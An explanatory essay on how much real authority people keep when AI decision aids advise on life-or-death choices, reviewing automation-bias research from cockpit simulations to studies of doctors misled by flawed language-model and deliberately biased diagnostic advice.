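# Human Authority in Life-or-Death Decisions Made with AI Decision Aids

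## What does it mean to hold authority over a decision that a machine advises on?

A decision aid is software that informs, warns, ranks or recommends while leaving the decision to a person. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, emergency dispatchers use them to sort calls, and armed forces use them to pick out possible targets and warn of attack. In most of these settings, a law, rank or professional licence still gives a person the authority to decide. Since at least the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have studied how people share work with automatic systems. Lawyers and philosophers now ask what the human decision is worth. People can die if the person deciding follows wrong advice from a machine or dismisses correct advice.

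Suppose a doctor is running an emergency department at three in the morning, with one monitored bed left and two patients who could use it. Triage software uses vital signs and blood results to estimate how likely each patient is to deteriorate. It gives the woman in bay 2 a score of 80 out of 100 and the man in bay 5 a score of 35. The man looks grey, which worries the doctor, and an ambulance will bring her another patient in ninety seconds. She gives the bed to the woman.

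The doctor had *formal authority* over that bed, meaning the recognised right and duty to make the decision, which comes from law, rank or professional role. *Effective authority* is actual influence over the outcome, and it belongs to whoever's judgement would have changed the outcome had it been different. If swapping the two scores would have given the man the bed, the score had a good deal of effective authority. If, with the original scores, no worry about the man that the doctor could realistically have formed in ninety seconds would have changed the decision, she had very little. Often both changes would have mattered, and then the doctor and the software share effective authority.

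Responsibility, meaning who has to answer for the result, is also separate. If the man dies, the inquiry will call the doctor, however much the score contributed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the classic way of automating an industrial plant, in which machines handle ordinary operation and the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. A person can therefore keep responsibility after losing most of their influence. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns against using that arrangement to deflect accountability for what a system does, and adds that including a human does not by itself improve the outcomes. A stricter standard, *meaningful human control*, requires the person to have the knowledge, time and power to shape the decision, not only approve it. The doctor had the power, but it is doubtful whether she had the knowledge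 and time.

### Where in the work the machine takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a system can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the emergency department, monitors gather pulse and oxygen readings and the triage software turns them into a score. Another program might propose who gets the bed, and yet another might assign it and page the porter. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and this department has automated most of the first two stages and none of the last.

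AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output. They accept, reject or revise what the software produces, which makes them the "final filter".

An older and better-known scheme uses a single scale of ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which is about the remote control of underwater vehicles. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts on its own, informing the person always at level 7, on request at level 8 and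 when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was a reply to the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report never set out to provide any. The scale has a different weakness when applied to authority, because most of its levels describe what happens once there are options to choose from, and an aid can determine the outcome before then.

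Suppose thirty people are waiting and the doctor's screen lists the ten with the highest scores. The man in bay 5 ranks fourteenth, and the software makes no recommendation about him. The doctor chooses freely among the ten and disagrees with half the scores, but she never considers him. A high enough score would have put him on her list, whereas her own opinion of him could change nothing because she never formed one. By the test above, effective authority over this patient lay entirely with the filter. On the ten-level scale, the display would rate about a 3.

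Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost or risk becomes a probability. Ji writes more about careers and access to services than hospital beds, but the same mechanism applies. This also makes it harder to attribute authority to the machine, because a person chose to list ten patients rather than twenty, perhaps a manager two years ago or an engineer at the vendor. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A score of "80 out of 100" is a prediction, and turning it into the recommendation "Give her the bed" requires a rule that people have to make.

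### In, on and out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the system does nothing until a person approves it, so a hospital bed stays empty until the doctor signs. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, so the software assigns the bed after sixty seconds unless the doctor cancels. With the *human out of the loop*, the system acts without giving anyone the chance to intervene, and the doctor learns who got the bed from the morning log. If the doctor is busy elsewhere and doesn't respond, the bed stays empty under the first arrangement but is filled under the second.

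These arrangements closely match three modes that Endsley and Kiris described in 1995. According to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation, the system "decides and acts" even in the mode where the human must concur. Being in the loop therefore gives a person the power to block a decision, but doesn't show that the person did any of the deciding.

Several more terms describe what can go wrong, or right, between a person and an aid.

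- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation. A lab mix-up inflates the woman's score, the software proposes her for the bed, and the doctor agrees.
- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The man is bleeding internally, his score stays low, and nobody looks again.
- *Under-reliance* is ignoring or rejecting advice that is right. The man's score jumps to 85, correctly, and the doctor blames a loose sensor.
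- An *override* is a human decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Giving the man the bed when the software proposes the woman is an override whether or not he needed it.
- *Calibrated reliance* is following the aid when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. The doctor trusts the score in most patients but discounts it in those on beta blockers, drugs that slow the pulse and so hide a warning sign.

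*Automation bias* is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to neglect evidence against it. It usually shows up as commission and omission errors, and AHRQ links it to time pressure and heavy workload. By contrast, repeated false or useless alerts can produce *alarm fatigue*, a weaker response to later alerts. Regular use of an aid may also lead to *deskilling*, the loss of unaided ability, which makes calibration harder because a doctor who can no longer judge a case alone has little to check the score against.

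### Measuring who moved the outcome

Nobody can rerun a night in the emergency department with different scores, but experiments can get fairly close by having a person answer a question, see the aid's advice, and answer again.

The influence of an AI's advice can be measured by the *switch fraction*, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) defines as the share of disagreeing first decisions that people change to match the AI. If a doctor and an aid disagree on 30 cases and the doctor switches to the aid's answer in 12, the switch fraction is 40%. This is a better measure than how often the final answer agrees with the advice, because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, that count includes people who had reached the same answer by themselves. Where the answer is a number, researchers use the *weight of advice*, the distance a person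 moved divided by the distance from their first answer to the advice. A doctor who puts a risk at 20%, sees the aid's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.75. Neither measure requires a known correct answer, which helps in fields where the correct answer is learned late or never.

Influence of this kind may be good or bad, so the next step is to separate right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found about half of them using a pair of ratios proposed in 2023:

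- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Both ratios exclude all cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found to be about as common, includes these cases, so it counts a doctor as over-relying on an aid even when the two made the same mistake independently. That seems wrong as a measure of effective authority, since the advice didn't change the doctor's decision.

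The broadest figures come from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists looking at skin lesions or doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies, and others were sorting beer reviews. People's first answers conflicted with the advice in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted correct advice 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong.

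People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their first answer. The advice was right and contradicted that answer in 21% of all cases, and it was wrong and contradicted it in 13%. By a rough calculation, the advice corrected about 7 answers in 100 and spoiled between 2 and 3. People kept their first answer in about 90, so the machine did not control most decisions, at least in these experiments.

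Such figures may understate an aid's influence at work. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, but on a ward the score is often on the screen before the doctor reaches the patient, so the doctor has no first answer to defend. The method also misses any influence a filter had on the first answer by choosing what the person saw. And most of the evidence comes from people without expertise in the task, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

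### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Hospitals and armies seldom record what staff would decide before seeing an aid's recommendation. They can easily log the recommendations and what staff did with them. The obvious measure to take from such a log is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff rejected. A rate near zero could result from rubber-stamping or from careful review of a very good aid.

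Take two invented reviewers, Adler and Brandt. Each handles 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and overrides 20. They work with different aids.

| | Adler | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Wrong recommendations from the aid | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 3 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 17 |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 164 |

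The log shows a 2% rejection rate for both Adler and Brandt. Adler reads every case and cuts the errors from 20 to 4. Brandt occasionally clicks "reject" to look busy, which raises his department's errors above the 150 that the aid would have made alone.

The arithmetic explains why. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. Then

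override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

An override rate alone is not enough to determine how often the machine is wrong, what share of its wrong recommendations a person overrides (*c*), and what share of its right ones they override (*f*). Adler has a *c* of 90% and an *f* of about 0.2%. For Brandt both are 2%, so his overrides have no connection with whether the advice was right. Adler's low override rate is also not evidence that she lacks effective authority. She let 980 recommendations stand, but if she had judged any of them differently, the result would have changed.

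A high override rate is no better evidence of human authority than a low one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to create an error as to remove one.

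The same experiment shows that how often people override advice doesn't measure how well they review it. People given the fullest display of advice overrode it less often than those given the barest (26% versus about 35%) and were more accurate (66.9% versus 61.8%). Yet they caught a smaller share of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%), though chance could account for that difference. Their accuracy was higher because they agreed more often with an aid that was usually right. Never overriding it would have scored 75%. The participants were amateurs pricing cars, with no feedback on their mistakes, so the numbers may not carry over to doctors, but agreeing more often with a usually correct aid can also raise doctors' accuracy while they catch fewer of its errors.

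*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in building and testing software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. This would reveal the problem with Brandt's reviewing, since with 20 overrides he cannot have caught more than 20 of 150 errors. But if he moved to Adler's department, the comparison would miss the problem, because his 2% override rate would match the aid's 2% error rate even though he caught almost none of the errors. The paper also says that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This is too harsh over a short period, because an aid that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of making no errors in 50 consecutive recommendations.

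*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would add the reasons for each rejection, the time spent on reviews and a close reading of individual cases. These measures help, but a reviewer can spend a long time on a case and still miss what is wrong with it. The direct way to tell Adler from Brandt is to know which recommendations were wrong. Where outcomes don't reveal that, an organisation can plant cases with known faults among the real ones, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests, and count how many each reviewer finds.

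## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine and ignore right advice?

Psychologists first measured automation bias by planting faults and counting how many people caught them, much as an organisation might test Adler and Brandt. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known laboratory experiment in 1999. Eighty students each flew a crude simulated aircraft on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when a gauge strayed into the red, and pressed another when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

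The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. It gave no alert on six, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, Skitka found that students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed the wrong recommendations 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

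Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events.

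Trained pilots did no better when the advice was wrong. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials, through simulated flights. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show an engine fire. They then made the alerting system report a fire that the other indicators did not confirm, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

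So the pilots knew the rule and broke it. Some may not have realised they were breaking it, because Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for any inquiry that relies on asking people whether they checked.

The false-fire scenario had no comparison group, but an earlier simulation did. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one.

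### Why people don't check

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and people avoid effort that rarely seems useful. Mosier and colleagues attribute automation bias to people using the machine's prompts as a "heuristic replacement" for looking at the evidence and weighing it themselves. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and "do what the aid recommends" is a good one when the aid is right 94% of the time, as it was for the students. But people who follow this rule will do what the aid recommends even when the gauges contradict it.

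According to Aviation Today, people may also follow a machine because they treat it as an authority figure and assume it is smarter than they are. In a 2010 synthesis that became a standard reference, Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to overtrust. They said overtrust also leads to *complacency*, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works.

The 1999 students don't fit this explanation well. On average they guessed that the aid was right about 81% of the time, well below the true figure, so if anything they trusted it too little. They still followed it when it contradicted the gauges, even though they all recalled that the gauges were accurate.

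One study found a strong link between believing that computers are superior and making commission errors, in a task where all the relevant evidence was easy to see. Later work by Skitka's group, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found only a weak link. Both results could be right if beliefs about the machine matter most when people can already see the contrary evidence, and the effort of finding it matters most when they can't.

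Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of it and follow the machine anyway. The doctor in the emergency department shows the weak form if she gives the bed to the woman with the high score and never looks at the man in bay 5. If she sees that he is grey and decides that the score must be right, it may be the strong form. More evidence on her screen might help with the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

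People also have limited attention. The students' joystick task never paused, so they had to divide their attention between steering and checking the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey made this kind of competition for attention central to their synthesis. But the aided students steered no better than the others and found the experiment just as hard, so any attention the aid saved did not visibly go into the flying. In a 2017 review, Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias where people had only one task, such as reading a heart trace that a computer had already interpreted.

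The aid's design also matters. Parasuraman and Manzey reported more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis, and more bias when it gives users no indication of confidence for each case.

Skitka's group suspected that people feel less responsible and try less hard when a computer is part of the team, just as they clap and cheer less loudly in a crowd than alone. If so, holding people accountable should help. When Mosier and colleagues did this with their pilots, it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only by going back through the data, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

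The last cause is *anchoring*, in which an initial number or answer influences later judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate visible. The AI's number influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. This doesn't prove bias, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. Experts also abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%, which is a clearer sign of harm.

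Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that labelling all of these errors "over-reliance" encourages people to prescribe more training, although training and new procedures do not address every cause. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software failed to mark may have been lazy, or she may have looked carefully, seen something faint, and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was nothing.

### Rare failures and lost practice

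Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the rare, difficult cases that designers did not know how to automate, while taking away the routine work that used to give operators practice for those cases.

She described how operators lose several kinds of ability. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over a chemical process may overcorrect and make it oscillate. Knowledge that people seldom use becomes harder to recall. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to develop. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without it. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less.

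Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, expecting people to tell when it is wrong gives them "an impossible task".

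That seems too strong for many decision aids. A doctor who could never match a triage score across a thousand patients can still notice that two blood samples have been swapped. Lost practice also can't explain the 1999 results, because those students had only just learned the task. They could read the gauges but often didn't, and simple arithmetic suggests why people in real jobs might stop checking too.

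Suppose an aid that recommends drug doses on a hospital ward is wrong once in 200 cases. A nurse sees 40 recommendations a shift, so an error appears about once every five shifts. If each check takes a minute, she spends 40 minutes a shift checking, or more than three hours for each error she finds. The other 199 checks only confirm the aid's recommendation.

If she stops checking, there is an 82% chance that her next shift will contain no errors and a 37% chance that her next five shifts will contain none. When an error does get past her, she may never hear of it, because the harm appears days later or looks like part of the illness. She notices the time saved on every shift but rarely sees the harm. Yet if one wrong dose in ten does serious harm, and her checks would catch every error, then checking prevents one serious injury for every 2,000 minutes of work, or about 33 hours, which most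 hospitals would presumably consider worthwhile.

A more accurate aid can lead to more errors reaching patients. Suppose the software errs once in 200 cases and the nurse catches 90% of its errors, so that one case in 2,000 still goes wrong. If a new version errs only once in 1,000 cases and she concludes, not unreasonably, that it no longer needs checking, one case in 1,000 will go wrong, twice as many as before. She would have to keep catching at least half of the software's errors for patients to be no worse off. Bainbridge similarly concluded that the most successful automated systems in industry may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

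### Why people dismiss right warnings

Bainbridge accepted that plants need automatic alarms because people cannot watch for rare events all day, but she warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help".

Alarm fatigue can develop even when people judge the alarm quite accurately. In a hypothetical ward, 10 of every 1,000 patient-hours involve a real deterioration. The monitor sounds in 9 of those 10 hours and in 10% of the other 990, producing 9 real alarms and 99 false ones. A nurse who assumes that the next alarm is false will be right 11 times in 12. If each visit takes five minutes, the false alarms take up more than eight hours of her time.

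Her belief is correct, but acting on it could still kill someone. The alarm has raised the chance that this patient is deteriorating from 1% to about 8%, which is high enough to justify a five-minute check. The manufacturer could set the alarm to sound less often, but then it would miss more patients, and a nurse who relies on its silence would miss them too. Tuning an aid to prevent either alarm fatigue or omission errors can therefore make the other worse.

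People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake also discount, avoid or override its later advice, even when the algorithm demonstrably outperforms human judgement, according to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the research. Dietvorst and colleagues named this *algorithm aversion* in 2015.

Losing some trust after an error is reasonable, and how much depends on the aid's earlier record. Suppose the nurse starts out 90% sure that her dosing aid is a good one, which is wrong once in 200 cases, and otherwise thinks it is a poor one, which is wrong once in 20. If its first recommendation is wrong, her confidence that it is good should drop to about 47%. If its first 199 recommendations are right and the next is wrong, she should still be more than 99.9% sure that it is good.

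But she can only reason like that if she knows the first 199 were right. If she stopped checking months ago, she has only seen the aid make a mistake. A person can follow an aid's errors for months without noticing and then abandon it over a single visible one, and the lack of checking contributes to both.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) expected that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about the right amount. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

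They tested the idea on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft with partly or wholly hidden markings belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in training.

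People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The measure of background combined two quiz questions with people's familiarity with AI and their experience of using it or writing code.

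The curve has the predicted shape, but it is fairly shallow, and few participants are at its far end. Only 25 of the 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions. The count of switches also includes both good and bad changes, and many participants had good reason to take advice, since the average practice score was 2.65 aircraft out of 5, barely better than chance.

Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes of answer that either fixed a mistake or created one. About half of these changes were fixes among people with little background in AI, rising to nearly 70% among those with the most. Knowing about AI seems to have helped these people judge when to follow advice.

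Confidence also played a part. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. Participants followed the human analyst more readily than the AI when both were fully trained, but followed the AI more readily when both were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do this work, though people who identify aircraft professionally have had more practice than the five rounds participants were given.

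### From warning lights to language models

The cockpit aids of the 1990s announced a handful of events, whereas a language model can produce a fluent answer, with reasons, to almost any question. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review, found limited research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces. The available evidence suggests that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions or reduce the bias. Putting more effort into verification made people less complacent about wrong recommendations. If this holds for language models, reading the reasons given for an answer will protect users less than checking the answer.

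*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) surveys more recent work and concludes that the older concerns extend to generative AI. Assistance can reduce scrutiny while leaving the impression that a person is firmly in charge. The paper also cites experiments in which people continued to reproduce an AI's biases after it had stopped advising them, an effect that counts of commission and omission errors would miss. Its own results come from a simulation with no human participants, so they add no new evidence about how people behave.

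People may also find it harder to learn how much to rely on general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A nurse can find out that a dosing aid is unreliable for small children and watch for that. But when a language model answers a hard question well, she has less reason than she might expect to trust its next answer to an easy one.

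Unlike many users of language models, the students in 1999 could also check the machine's advice at a glance, against gauges that were always right. A doctor who asks a model about a rare drug interaction may need half an hour to check the reply against the literature. If effort stops people from checking, she will check less often than the students did. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only when the person had access to contrary evidence, so some of her mistakes might not qualify, even though the patient would still get the wrong drug.

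## How do AI recommendations change what doctors decide?

Doctors increasingly ask language models for help with diagnosis. Researchers mostly use vignettes, which are short written case descriptions, to study how this affects doctors' decisions. Each vignette has a known right answer, and experimenters can plant errors in the advice without hurting anyone. The results show whether advice changes a doctor's answer, but not whether it would help or harm patients. Only a few large trials have followed real patients.

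In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues planted errors of this kind. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, or ignore them and use conventional resources. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the model's recommendations unmodified. The other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

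Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unmodified advice averaged 84.9% and doctors shown errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that looking at the advice was optional and that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

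These averages include the three vignettes on which everyone got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors shown errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, roughly 29 percentage points below the other group. That is a large drop for doctors who had just taken a course on evaluating AI output. They still got most of the flawed cases right, either because they never read the advice or because they read and rejected it. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help more doctors reject flawed advice.

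### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial may have measured the ordinary effect of false information, which might have lowered scores just as much if it had come from a confident but mistaken colleague.

The trial cannot show whether the errors did more harm because they came from an AI, since both groups got their advice from one. Testing this would require another group of doctors who saw the same errors in the same words but believed a senior colleague had written them. If their scores fell just as far, attributing the advice to an AI would have made no difference. If scores fell further when the advice was attributed to the AI, the difference would be automation bias in a narrow sense, the extra weight people give to advice because a machine produced it. The researchers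 would also need a group that received correct advice from the supposed colleague, since doctors might consult a colleague's notes more often than a chatbot's.

Horowitz and Kahn made this comparison with aircraft identification, and their participants followed a fully trained human analyst more readily than a fully trained AI. If doctors behave the same way, bias in the narrow sense could be zero or even negative. That would not make patients safer, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever suggested it, and a model can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it. But the remedy depends on the cause. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI makes much more sense if they trust machines too much than if they would believe any plausible second opinion.

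A hospital deciding whether to adopt an aid also needs to know how doctors do without advice. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of a 2026 article by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends judging language models by whether doctor and model together perform better than human reasoning alone. The Pakistani trial had no group of doctors working alone, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Some older experiments did include such a group. In a small Japanese study from 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 physicians read 16 vignettes with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another 11 read them without it. The list omitted the right diagnosis in half the cases.

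The best-known experiment to measure doctors' accuracy without AI is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways. They were right 73.0% of the time on two vignettes without AI. They then saw three vignettes with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older.

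The standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. So bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice, at least on vignettes. At those rates, the aid would lower accuracy overall if its predictions were biased in more than about one case in five. The threshold was similar for the students in Skitka's flight simulation.

Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The heat maps should have revealed the bias in the biased models, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the heat maps gained 4.4 points with the standard model but still lost 9.1 points with the biased models. That loss was smaller than the loss without heat maps, but the difference could be due to chance.

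In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues pointed out that automation bias may benefit patients wherever the model performs well. This makes sense if automation bias means any habit of deferring to the machine, but sounds odd if it means giving advice more weight than it deserves. Much of the dispute in medicine comes from people using the term in both ways.

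### When recoveries contradict the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) let doctors see what happened to their patients, unlike the experiments described above. The 223 doctors, recruited online, took part in two experiments about "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease with an unproven drug treatment. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

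In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Each doctor left about ten more patients untreated in the second group than in the first, so about five fewer recovered. Afterwards the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

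In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Doctors still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but doctors rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

The first result reflects less badly on the doctors than it seems to. The average doctor treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 "less sensitive" ones, and saw about 70% of each group recover. Samples that small can't rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points, so a doctor with some reason to trust the labels could reasonably have still believed there was a modest difference.

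The second is harder to excuse. An average doctor treated about 35 patients, left about 25 untreated, and saw the same share of each group recover. That is enough evidence to reject an effect anywhere near as large as the doctors reported. But part of the explanation may be unrelated to AI. In both experiments the rating for "highly sensitive" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some doctors may have reported that figure and forgotten that many patients would have recovered without treatment.

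Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and work in a profession that trains most of its members to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. In the first experiment, neither their opinion of AI in general nor their rating of this AI's reliability predicted how closely they followed the labels.

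The same team had earlier run the experiments with ordinary internet users, without explicitly saying that an AI produced the labels, and found the same pattern. This gives some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since a wrong label seems to mislead people whether or not they are told it came from an AI. But the two studies also used different kinds of participants, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the stated source of the labels.

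### Counting the right answers that advice spoils

A stricter measure of automation bias counts only cases in which a doctor was right before seeing incorrect advice and wrong afterward. Medical researchers call such a case a negative consultation. The 7% rate in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measures negative consultations.

Each of the 28 experts judged 20 images, which produced 560 AI-assisted answers. The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample below this minimum, the laboratory may sequence it, miss a mutation, and give the patient's doctors false confidence in the wrong therapy.

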